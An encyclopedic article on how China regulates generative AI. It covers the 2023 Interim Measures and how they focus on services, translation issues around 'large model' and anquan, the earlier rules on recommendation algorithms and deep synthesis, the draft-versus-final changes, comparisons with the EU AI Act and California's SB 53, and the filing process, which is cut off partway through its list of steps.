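# Generative AI and large models as the objects of Chinese AI regulation

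## What the terms mean and which agencies write the rules

China regulates generative artificial intelligence (AI), software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, mainly through rules for companies that offer it to the public. The central regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. In everyday speech, Chinese officials and companies call the systems behind these services "large models" (*da moxing*). Western governments initially used other terms. The European Union's AI Act has a chapter on "general-purpose AI models", British policy uses the term "frontier AI", and a 2023 US executive order referred specifically to "dual-use" models.

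A regulator has to name the thing it regulates, and the name decides who has duties and when those duties begin.

### Four points at which a rule can begin

China's Interim Measures apply once a company opens a generative AI service to the public. Article 2 of the official text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), covers the use of generative AI to provide content-generating services to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

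A rule can also apply to content, whatever system produced it, as a duty to label synthetic video does. Chinese regulators mostly combine this approach with rules on services. A company comes under the rules when it offers a service to the public, and whether it complies depends largely on what the service generates.

A computing-power trigger depends on how much arithmetic went into training a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the two best-known thresholds. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) is presumed to carry "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. US Executive Order 14110 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and the burden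 falls only on the few rich companies that reach the threshold.

The last option is measured capability, meaning what a model can do in tests. The AI Act also uses this, placing a model in the systemic-risk class if evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it has them.

The choice affects which companies are regulated. If a company trains a very powerful model and keeps it for its own engineers, the Interim Measures impose no duties on the company, because the public cannot use the model. A rule based on computing power alone would already apply, and a rule based on capability would apply once somebody tested the model. If a small firm puts a chat window on top of another company's model and opens it to users in Shanghai, the firm is a provider with its own duties under the Chinese rules, but a computing-power threshold would not cover it. Asia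 Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* criticises the Interim Measures for putting model developers and application builders into one category of "providers", with little on how the two should divide the work, and for giving no specific guidance to developers who release their models openly.

Caputo argues that computing-power thresholds assume bigger training runs are the main source of new abilities. Companies have since gained a good deal from "reasoning", in which a model does more computation while it answers, and a threshold on training may miss those gains. Caputo adds that the AI Act's drafters wrote "models" into the law shortly before "systems" and "agents" became important sources of risk. The service trigger depends on whether a product is offered to the public, so it still applies when developers change how they build their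 products. However, it doesn't cover a dangerous model that is used only internally.

### The rival terms

| English term | Chinese | Literal meaning | What the name picks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI service | 生成式人工智能服务 (*shengchengshi rengong zhineng fuwu*) | generating-type artificial intelligence service | an offer to users |
| Large model | 大模型 (*da moxing*) | big model | size |
| Foundation model | 基础模型 (*jichu moxing*) | base model | a role: other products build on it |
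| Frontier AI | 前沿人工智能 (*qianyan rengong zhineng*) | front-edge artificial intelligence | rank among today's models |
| General-purpose AI model | 通用人工智能模型 (*tongyong rengong zhineng moxing*) | general-use artificial intelligence model | range of tasks |

All five terms can apply to a single product. A leading Chinese chatbot is a generative AI service, and its underlying model is large, serves as a foundation for other products, handles many kinds of task and may be near the frontier.

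The Interim Measures define generative AI technology broadly, as models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio and video, but the word "service" limits what the rules cover. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Han Kun (汉坤律师事务所), shows that the draft, which the regulator published in April 2023, named the development of generative AI products alongside their use. The final text has no such wording. A national standard, 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), also covers generative AI services, defined as those provided to the public. It uses the term "foundation model" only in passing, in a recommendation that providers disclose which one they use.

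"Large model" has a looser meaning. *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设*, by the legal scholars 陈 and 董 (2025), describes a machine-learning model whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can run from billions to trillions. It divides large models into general, industry and specialised "vertical" models. Such a wide parameter range would make a poor legal threshold, and the scope article of the Interim Measures does not contain the term.

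Caputo quotes a definition of "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model can therefore drop out of the category as newer ones are released, even if it hasn't changed. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Caputo finds the lower limit of this category unclear, and asks whether it includes GPT-3 or even GPT-2, two early language models from the American company OpenAI.

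The European term also translates badly. Its Chinese version begins with *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which Chinese writers commonly use for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine with broad, human-like competence. A 2025 policy commentary on the news site 环球网 defines the phrase in roughly that way, as a system that learns efficiently and can set and complete its own tasks in a complex, changing environment. A Chinese reader could therefore mistake a European rule about existing products for one about a future machine. *Tongyong da moxing*, "general-use large model", is the closer match. English-speaking analysts also blur the distinction. Asia Society's paper lists the Interim Measures under "general-purpose AI", although that category does not determine their scope.

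### Where "da moxing" came from

AI researchers used the term "large model" well before regulators needed one. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and Chinese teams set out to match it, with size as the obvious measure. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, used parameter counts as a rough proxy for performance when it compared Chinese and Western models, and noted that PanGu-α (207 billion) and Yuan 1.0 (245 billion) were larger than GPT-3.

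The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, launched its WuDao 1.0 models in March 2021. English had no settled term for such models yet. Xinhua Silk Road's *Beijing launches China's first super-large intelligent model system* (2021), dated 22 March, uses "super-large-scale intelligent model system", and Synced's *China's GPT-3?* (2021), published the next day, uses "large-scale pretraining model". "Super-large-scale" somewhat overstated the models' size. WuDao 1.0 was a family of four models, and the largest whose size Synced gives had 11.3 billion parameters, about a fifteenth as many as GPT-3.

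WuDao 2.0 followed on 1 June 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times GPT-3's count. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because WuDao used a "mixture of experts" design, in which each input passes through only part of the model. At the launch, BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, was already using *da moxing* as a technical term. According to *全球最大智能模型"悟道2.0"在京发布* (华, 2021), published in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, Zhang called "large model plus large computing power" a feasible path to artificial general intelligence. He compared large models to power plants that use data as fuel and supply intelligence to every application on the grid.

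Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021, so the Chinese word cannot be a translation of it. They chose "foundation" to stress that such a model is unfinished in itself and serves as a common base for many others. Chinese writers soon treated the two terms as equivalents. An October 2021 article from the same newspaper, 环球网's *同一模型完成多场景任务 人工智能大模型或加速技术落地*, reported that researchers in China used *da moxing* for what the Stanford scholars called foundation models.

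The article contrasts large models with "small models", which a team trains on labelled data for one application and has to retrain for the next. BAAI's director, Huang Tiejun, said that a large model could handle many tasks with little or no further training, so small businesses could use it without hiring specialists. The article describes the change as one from *da lian moxing* (everybody smelting models) to *lian da moxing* (smelting big models), a pun that echoes the backyard steel campaign of the 1950s. In this usage "large" already implied "general" and "reusable", and Zhang's "power plant" and Stanford's "foundation" describe similar concepts.

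The terms differ more in the worries they raise for a reader. "Foundation" suggests that every product built on a model will inherit its defects, a point the Stanford researchers stressed. "Frontier" suggests unknown territory. "Large" suggests neither, but people who used the word were well aware of the problem of inherited defects. Huang discussed it, along with biased training data, in the same article.

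By 2022 the term was common in research and industry, and "big model" had become its usual English form. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), a survey released on 26 March, covered sixteen topics, from data and computing systems to governance and protein research. One of its authors, Sha Yuan, withdrew it on 20 April, so it has little standing as a technical reference, but it is still good evidence of how Chinese researchers spoke at the time. That April, Huawei's software project MindSpore titled a forum *AI大模型时代正在到来，模型真的越大越好吗？* (2022), or "The era of large AI models is arriving: is bigger really better?" In July, Liu and Jiang (2022), of the retailer JD.com and Tianjin University, wrote of "the Big Model era" in *Dive into Big Model Training*. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November, so the term was already in use when the chatbot boom reached China.

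The government then adopted the term "large model". The premier's 2025 work report, the government's annual statement of policy, called for support for the wide application of large models, according to *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (王, 郝 and colleagues, 2025), a study from the state-run China Internet Network Information Center. *大模型一体机应用研究报告* (中国信息通信研究院, 2025), from a state research institute, is devoted to "large model all-in-one machines", which package the hardware and software that an office needs to run a model on its own premises. *大模型概念、技术与应用实践* (林, 2026) is the text of a popular lecture that Lin Ziyu of Xiamen University gave for the 129th time in February 2026. Earlier audiences included district civil servants, lawyers and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

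English translations of *da moxing* ("big model") vary. A national standard on testing, 国家市场监督管理总局's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法* (2025), uses "large-scale model" in its official English title. An education standard, 世界数字教育联盟's *教育大模型 总体参考框架* (2025), uses "large model". A guide from the Internet Society of China, an industry association, departs furthest from the Chinese wording: 中国互联网协会's *人工智能通用大模型合规管理体系 指南* (2025) translates *tongyong da moxing* as "general-purpose foundational model". An English reader who sees "foundation model" in a translated Chinese document therefore cannot assume that the drafters had the Stanford idea, or any Western rule, in mind, because the original term may just be "big model".

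### Safety, security and *anquan*

A second translation problem affects nearly every document in this field. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), where English has "safety" and "security". Article 3 of the Interim Measures contains the phrase 国家坚持发展和安全并重. Two translations are equally correct:

- "The state gives equal weight to development and safety."
- "The state gives equal weight to development and security."

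The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security". "Safety" sounds like the aim of a product regulator who wants to prevent accidents, while "security" sounds like the aim of a government guarding against enemies and unrest. Chinese speakers can narrow the sense with a compound, such as *guojia anquan* (national security) or *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity), but Article 3 uses *anquan* alone.

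Official translators have rendered the Chinese word *anquan* as both "security" and "safety". TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drafted the 2025 standard on generative AI services, whose English title reads "Basic security requirements". The committee's main guidance on AI risk is called the "AI Safety Governance Framework" in English.

The documents' contents also mix security and safety. An annex to the "security" standard lists risks including incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination, infringement of privacy, and badly wrong answers in settings such as medical advice. The standard uses "security data annotation" for the labelling work that makes a model's answers less harmful, which a Western laboratory would call safety training. The risks listed in a Chinese document on AI *anquan* are therefore a much better guide to what it covers than the document's English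 title.

### Who writes the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on generative AI, as the procedure behind the Interim Measures shows. The CAC adopted the text at its own executive meeting on 23 May 2023. Six other bodies then agreed to it: the state planning commission, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The order is dated 10 July. The CAC also runs the filing system (*bei'an*), a registration that in practice works as approval before launch. It had supervised services and content for years, which gave it reason to start from them.

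The Ministry of Science and Technology supports research and has issued ethical principles for AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the industry and plans its technical standards. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) set out which AI standards China should write. MIIT issued them jointly with other agencies and the Communist Party office that shares its staff with the CAC. Any general AI law would have to go through the National People's Congress, the legislature. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft of such a law on its legislative plan in June 2023.

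The standards bodies also treat "service" and "large model" separately. TC260 wrote the standard on generative AI services, which supports filing and concentrates on services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. TC28, the committee for information technology, is responsible for the series on large models. The testing standard in that series measures performance on tasks from sorting texts to answering questions about videos, so that users can compare the more than one hundred products and rankings available. It gives China an official method for measuring what a large model can do, but attaches no regulatory duty to a high score.

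The two committees draw on some of the same organisations to draft their standards. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to MIIT, is listed first among the drafting organisations in both standards. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group and iFlytek also helped to draft both. BAAI worked on the large-model standard, and the AI company DeepSeek worked on the services standard.

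### How the instruments rank

Chinese documents on AI differ greatly in legal force. From strongest to weakest, the main kinds are:

1. **Laws** (*falü*) come from the National People's Congress or its standing committee. The Interim Measures cite four as their basis: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. Administrative regulations from the State Council rank just below laws.
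2. **Departmental rules** (*bumen guizhang*) come from ministries and bodies such as the CAC. They bind companies, and the Interim Measures are one of them. Their lower rank shows in the penalties. Article 21 refers first to the punishments in existing laws and regulations. Where those are silent, the authorities can warn a provider, criticise it publicly, order it to correct the fault and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service.
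3. **National standards** carry the prefix GB if they are mandatory and GB/T if they are recommended. The 2025 standards on generative AI services and on testing large models are both GB/T. A recommended standard can still matter a great deal to a company if officials use it to judge a filing.
4. **Guidance** includes TC260's technical documents and its AI Safety Governance Framework. A company that ignores it breaks no law. Standards from industry associations, such as the Internet Society of China's, are likewise voluntary.

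Summaries can easily blur the difference between binding rules and voluntary guidance. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, warn that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a binding law does and still carry no penalty. In their report, 王 and colleagues list the Interim Measures, MIIT's guide to standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework together as "policy documents" that give the industry a firm institutional basis, but only the Interim Measures allow an official to order a company to suspend its service.

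## The rules of 2021 to 2023, from recommendation algorithms to chatbots

The Interim Measures took most of their mechanisms from two earlier sets of CAC rules. One covers recommendation algorithms, which choose what a user sees next in a news or video feed, and came into force on 1 March 2022. The other covers "deep synthesis", a Chinese term for media that AI creates or alters, and came into force on 10 January 2023. Both apply to companies that offer services over the internet, and neither sets a threshold for model size or ability.

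### Recommendation algorithms and the registry

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Sheehan (2024) traces the first set of rules to a dispute over a news app. Jinri Toutiao, from the company that later created TikTok, used an algorithm to give each reader a personal feed, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. That December its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, replied the same month that algorithms made editors-in-chief more necessary. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised. In Sheehan's account, the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but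 Toutiao used software to make that decision.

In December 2020 a plan from the party's Central Committee called for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC published a draft on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and signed the final version with three other agencies that December. DigiChina, a Stanford University translation project, published the text in English as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Providers must promote "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in lists of trending topics, and users can switch off personalized recommendations. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the Chinese text.

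Some articles have little to do with content. Article 20 protects the pay and rest of workers whose shifts an algorithm sets. Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that it was prompted by a September 2020 magazine investigation into food-delivery riders who ran red lights to meet an app's deadlines. This is unusually direct evidence of the origin of a Chinese rule, and most explanations of the later rules on generative AI have weaker evidence behind them.

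The provisions also created the algorithm registry, which later rules reused. Under Article 24, a provider has ten working days after starting a service to submit its name, the form of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a summary for publication. If the documents are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display on its website or app. As written, the rule requires registration after launch, but in practice the process became much stricter for chatbots, as the next section describes.

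*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) compares the algorithm registry to scaffolding, because regulators can use it for each new rule without building a new procedure. The registry also gave officials practice with the technology. At early meetings, they reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that company representatives resorted to metaphors to explain it. Companies had to file separately for each algorithm, and some had to make more than five filings for a single app.

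Article 2 of the provisions already covered "generative or synthetic" algorithms, so the registry could include generative AI with little adjustment. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. About 87 per cent of the entries concerned generative AI.

### The opinion-and-mobilisation test

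Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation capacity" have to register. This phrase was in use before the CAC began drafting rules for chatbots. A translated extract from DigiChina shows that, under 2017 rules on new technology in online news, it determined how thorough an assessment should be.

A CAC regulation of November 2018 gave the phrase a definition, which DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) translates. The definition has two parts:

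- The first is a list of services: forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming, information sharing and mini-apps.
- The second is a catch-all for any other internet service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions, or that can incite people "to engage in specific activities".

A company whose service meets the test must assess its own security or hire someone to do it. It must send the report to the local internet regulator and the police before it launches the service, or before it adds a technology that greatly changes the service's influence on opinion. The assessment covers the company's moderators, user identity checks, logs of who posted what, means of stopping illegal information, and arrangements for helping the police and state security. A model's skill at chemistry or hacking would not affect whether a service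 meets the test.

The definition suits a forum better than a chatbot. A chatbot talks to one user at a time and does not publish the conversation, and neither part of the definition mentions machine-written answers. The catch-all is broad enough to include chatbots if officials want it to. Pi and colleagues find that in practice the filing duty applies to all public-facing AI services, including image generators and APIs open to outside users.

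### Deep synthesis

The second set of rules began with face-swapping. In February 2019 an anonymous user posted a clip from a 1994 television drama with one actress's face replaced by another's. It spread at once, and the user withdrew it within two days and apologised. That August a face-swapping app called Zao topped Apple's Chinese download chart. In November 2019 the CAC and two other bodies issued rules requiring labels on fabricated audio and video. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hurried response to Zao and finds their scope vague.

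Chinese officials and journalists were then using a direct translation of "deepfake". Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, had commercial plans for AI-made media, which gave it a reason to dislike the word. In May 2020 its research institute published a report that called "deepfake" an unscientific label for the whole field and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. Sheehan finds no earlier use of the new term in Chinese state media. The term appeared in the title of the CAC's draft in January 2022.

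How the term reached the drafters is unknown. Tencent may have lobbied for it, or officials may have picked it up themselves. The change may also have hurt the company, because both the new name and the rules covered far more than face swaps. Sheehan does not settle whether Tencent's report widened the scope or the regulators had planned a wide scope from the start.

The final definition of deep synthesis includes technology for writing text and for "question-and-answer dialogues", according to the copy of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Chatbots therefore fell under these provisions from the day they took effect. Providers must verify users' real identities, review what users type and what the system produces, and mark the output. They must label it conspicuously where a synthetic voice,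 face or conversation might mislead the public. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing.

Article 19 extends the filing duty to "technical supporters", organisations that supply the technology behind someone else's service. This let regulators reach developers that have no users of their own.

The CAC and two ministries signed the provisions on 25 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later.

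CAC officials soon decided that the new provisions were not enough. Sheehan gives several reasons. The drafters had been thinking about deepfakes, and labels do less to counter false text than false video. They also had not anticipated that large language models could do many different jobs. And the provisions covered only services delivered over the internet, so they would not apply to generative products that worked offline.

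### The April draft and the July text

By February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group, a financial technology company, to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. The CAC published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April and took comments until 10 May. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) provides the draft in Chinese and English. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) provides the final text, which changed most of the provisions that mattered to companies.

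| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: developing or using generative AI products to serve the public | Art. 2: using generative AI technology to serve the public, with an exclusion for work not offered to the public |
| Values | Art. 4: output must reflect the core socialist values | Art. 4: providers and users must uphold them |
| Accuracy of output | Art. 4: output must be true and accurate | Art. 4: effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
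| Training data | Art. 7: the provider must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Art. 7: effective measures to increase those qualities |
| Assessment and filing | Art. 6: every service to the public | Art. 17: services that meet the opinion-and-mobilisation test |
| Faulty output | Art. 15: filtering, and retraining or similar steps within three months | Art. 14: prompt action on illegal content, correction of the model and a report to the authorities |
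| Users' identities | Art. 9: real names required | No such article |
| Fines | Art. 20: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: no separate fine |
| Support for industry | Art. 3: a single article | Arts. 3, 5 and 6: shared computing power, public training data and international cooperation |

The draft was already limited to services for the public, although commentators often describe this limit as a concession in the final text. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, a news analysis from July 2023, calls the words "to the public" an important addition. The misunderstanding may come from translation, since DigiChina's English version of Article 2 splits the sentence in two, so that the rules seem to cover "research, development, and use" of generative products whether or not the public has access. The Chinese sentence covers those who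 develop or use such products to serve the public in mainland China.

The two real changes are that the final text drops the reference to development and adds a paragraph excluding work not offered to the public. Under the draft, a laboratory building a product for later release might have wondered whether its duties had already begun. The final wording removes most of that doubt.

The Interim Measures do not define "public", as Conventus Law (2023) notes, so it is open to interpretation whether a tool available to every student at a large university serves the public. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) calls the exclusion clumsy because it lists kinds of institution, such as companies, universities and industry associations, when the deciding question is who can use the service.

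Article 22 defines generative AI technology, providers and users. A provider is any organisation or individual that uses the technology to offer generative AI services, including through a programming interface that lets other software call the model. A user is anyone who generates content with such a service. The Measures do not define developers separately, so a company that trains a model has duties under them only if it is also a provider.

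Language models produce fluent false statements, and no developer in 2023 could guarantee that a model would not. Before the final text was published, Sheehan called the draft's accuracy requirements potentially impossible to meet. The final version, issued in July, requires providers to make an effort, which PwC describes as a move from an absolute obligation to one of due diligence. Some summaries missed this change. Conventus Law, for example, still lists accurate and truthful content among the things a provider must ensure, which is closer to the draft than to the final Article 4.

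**Values and prohibited content.** Article 4 of the Measures sets out a duty to uphold the core socialist values, twelve officially approved values that range from prosperity and harmony to patriotism. It also lists forbidden content: inciting people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, harming the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information. The final text drops the draft's ban on anything that "may upset economic order or social order" and ties the list to content that laws and regulations already prohibit. Even so, this part of the draft changed much less than the articles on accuracy. These rules apply to every service the Measures cover, including those that do not have to file.

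Earlier Chinese rules separated the producers of online content from the platforms that carried it, which had to manage what others posted. Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes the provider of a generative service responsible as a producer of online content, even though users' prompts help shape the answers. Article 14 adds platform-like duties to stop illegal content, act against users who break the law, keep records and report to the authorities. The final text softens the draft a little by requiring a service agreement with registered users. PwC reads this as a way for providers and users to share risk, and warns that users may have to accept unfair terms.

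The draft's maximum fine of 100,000 yuan, roughly $14,000, was trivial for a large technology company. Suspension was the serious threat, and the final text kept it. Providers can still be fined under the laws that Article 21 cites, such as the Personal Information Protection Law. They may also be fined for failing to file with the algorithm registry, because the recommendation provisions cover generative algorithms and set a fine for this the same size as the draft's.

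Dropping the three-month deadline for retraining probably mattered more to developers. The China Project notes that the deadline would have forced companies to keep adjusting older models outside their normal development cycle, a burden that would have been especially heavy for people who release models openly.

Some concessions in the Interim Measures were smaller than they looked. The Measures dropped the duty to check users' real names, but Article 9 of the deep synthesis provisions still contains it, and those provisions cover chatbots. The narrower wording on assessment and filing exempts few services offered to the public if officials treat nearly all of them as able to influence public opinion.

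The final text, issued in July, cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as a legal basis, which the draft did not. Article 3 sets out a "tolerant and cautious" approach that varies with the type of service, and Article 6 promotes shared computing resources and the opening of public data for training. These articles state policy that a company could not enforce against an official. The final text also added controls. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other bodies block a service offered from abroad that breaks Chinese rules, and Article 23 makes foreign investment in generative AI services subject to the laws on foreign investment.

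### Why the object became a service

Analysts have offered several explanations for the Chinese focus on services. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

Existing templates are the best-documented influence on the Interim Measures, because the Measures cite the earlier rules by name. Under Article 12, providers follow the deep synthesis provisions for labelling, and under Article 17 they follow the recommendation provisions for filing. Other parts of the Measures have close counterparts in the older rules.

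| Part of the Interim Measures | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Opinion-and-mobilisation test (Art. 17) | Security assessment rules of 2018, Art. 2 |
| Algorithm filing (Art. 17) | Recommendation provisions, Art. 24 |
| Labels on images and video (Art. 12) | Deep synthesis provisions, Arts. 16 and 17 |
| Duties over training data (Arts. 7 and 8) | Deep synthesis provisions, Art. 14, in much shorter form |
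| Stopping and reporting illegal content (Art. 14) | Recommendation provisions, Art. 9; deep synthesis provisions, Art. 10 |
| Complaint channels (Art. 15) | Recommendation provisions, Art. 22; deep synthesis provisions, Art. 12 |

All of these tools require a company that provides a service to users. A regulator who wanted to reuse them quickly therefore had good reason to keep the service as the object of regulation, though this is a modest inference.

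The CAC's remit may also help explain why the rules were framed around services. The agency's central task is to control online content, and the titles of both earlier sets of provisions refer to "internet information services". The Ministry of Science and Technology, which is mainly responsible for research, signed neither. Sheehan calls the CAC a logical leader for the first rules but doubts that it could keep that position if regulation moved on to frontier research. The remit's effect on the framing is an inference, and there is some evidence against a strong version of it. The CAC's April draft named development and set demanding conditions for training data, so the agency was willing to regulate some development work.

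Sheehan identifies ChatGPT's success as the trigger for the new rules. The timing supports this, since a full draft was ready less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Its success explains less well why China chose to regulate chatbots, because European legislators were reacting to the same product when they added rules for general-purpose *models* to the AI Act.

The lack of a foreign alternative may have mattered more. When the CAC issued the Interim Measures, no major government had yet adopted a computing-power threshold for AI models. The US executive order came in October 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on their threshold that December. According to Sheehan, Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the AI Act, but it moved too slowly and they had to go ahead without it. The CAC was also badly placed to devise a technical threshold itself, since its officials had recently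 needed metaphors to understand a company's algorithms. This too is inference, as no drafter is on record as having considered a threshold.

The final July text was easier to comply with than the draft, which companies, scholars and officials had debated in public. Pressure from industry and other ministries is a popular explanation for the changes, but it is mostly conjecture. The China Project says only that the softer language was "likely" a result of consultation with industry. Nobody has published a company's submission and matched it to a changed article, whereas Sheehan's interviews connect the magazine investigation to the protection of delivery riders.

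The argument about ministries is weaker still. The CAC issued the draft alone, while seven agencies signed the final text, as listed at the head of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023). The State Council normally lists the state planning commission and the science ministry before the ministries of industry and public security, so their order here does not show the emphasis on innovation that The China Project sees in it. The extra signatures are not unusual either, since the CAC had issued both earlier drafts alone and then brought in other agencies for the final versions. The new signatories may well have argued for a lighter text, and an economic planner and a research ministry had reasons to, but their signatures do not prove that they did.

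Comments on the April draft came too late to produce the service framing, because the draft was already titled as measures for generative AI services and already applied to those who served the public. The comments may have led to the explicit exclusion for research and internal use, and to the softer duties.

### One model under three sets of rules

The practical effect of the framing is easiest to see by comparing four uses of one model. Suppose a company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, has annual revenue of more than $500 million, and does business in mainland China, the European Union and California.

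That puts it above both the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and California's. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

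| How the company uses the model | Interim Measures | EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only inside the company | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Sold to other firms | Only if it reaches the public | Yes | Yes |
| Opened as a public chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Released as open weights | Probably not for the release alone | Yes | Yes |

Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes a model that its developer uses only internally, however capable the model is. California's SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it has begun to train a frontier model. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of such risk from internal use. The EU's AI Act can be read either way on models used only internally. A developer must notify the European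 Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. But the Act defines a provider as somebody who places a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out research and development before that point. One of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but do not bind, states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

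When a developer sells access to a model to other firms, both Western laws apply, and SB 53 also requires a public transparency report when the developer first makes the model available to others. Whether China's Interim Measures apply depends on how the customer uses the model. If a bank buys access so that its analysts can summarise documents, the Measures do not apply because no service reaches the public. If the bank uses the model to run a chatbot for its account holders, it becomes a provider under the Measures.

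It is less clear whether the Interim Measures cover the company that sold the model. PwC reads the final text as covering only those who serve the public directly. Conventus Law thinks that a company whose programming interface lets the public generate content is also a provider, and Article 22 does mention such interfaces. Many suppliers file anyway. Pi and colleagues find that a fifth of all registry entries are in a category for companies that provide generative AI as technical support to business clients. This category matches the duty that the older deep synthesis provisions place on technical supporters, so those provisions partly fill the gap in the Interim Measures.

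If the company opens the model as a public chatbot, all three regimes apply, for different reasons. The CAC wrote the Interim Measures for this case. The Chinese duties concern the service and its answers, and cover the values the answers express, the legality of the training data, complaints and filing. Under the two Western laws, the provider's additional duties concern severe risks from the model itself, and would stay the same if the company took the chatbot offline and sold the model to firms.

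When a company releases a model as open weights, it publishes the model's parameters, and anybody can download and run them. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from paperwork but not those with systemic risk, and SB 53 makes no exception for open release. The Interim Measures do not mention open weights. A file of parameters generates no content until somebody runs it, so the natural reading is that publishing it is not a generative AI service. On that reading, the provider is whoever hosts the model for the public in mainland China. Officials could still argue that the developer is a technical supporter under the deep synthesis provisions. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes weights and also runs a public chatbot, had two entries in the registry by November 2025. Because it does both, its entries do not show whether publishing the weights alone would have required a filing.

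A smaller model, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, still falls under the European presumption but not under SB 53. Below 10^25 operations, a model meets neither threshold, but a public chatbot built on it has the same duties under the Interim Measures.

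## How a service is tested and filed before release

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the public in mainland China must normally complete two filings. The algorithm filing goes through the CAC's online registry. The other applies only to generative AI, and officials call it "large model filing" (*da moxing bei'an*), a term that the Interim Measures do not use. According to a guide for companies in Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the term generally means the filing for launching a generative AI service. Despite the name, the company files the service it offers to the public rather than the underlying model.

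The Interim Measures provide a thin legal basis for this second filing, because the registry rules they rely on allow filing after launch. Approval before launch developed through practice. Pi and colleagues describe large-model filing as a mix of online submission and repeated consultation and testing with local CAC offices, and find no explicit legal basis for it.

The tests come from two successive documents titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. TC260 released the first, a technical document numbered TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The English title comes from translations of both documents by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

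### From finished model to filing number

The Guangzhou guide sets out six steps:

1. The company reports to the internet office of its province and receives a filing form.
2. It prepares the documents that the form and the official assessment points call for.
3. It assesses its own service, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It hands the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
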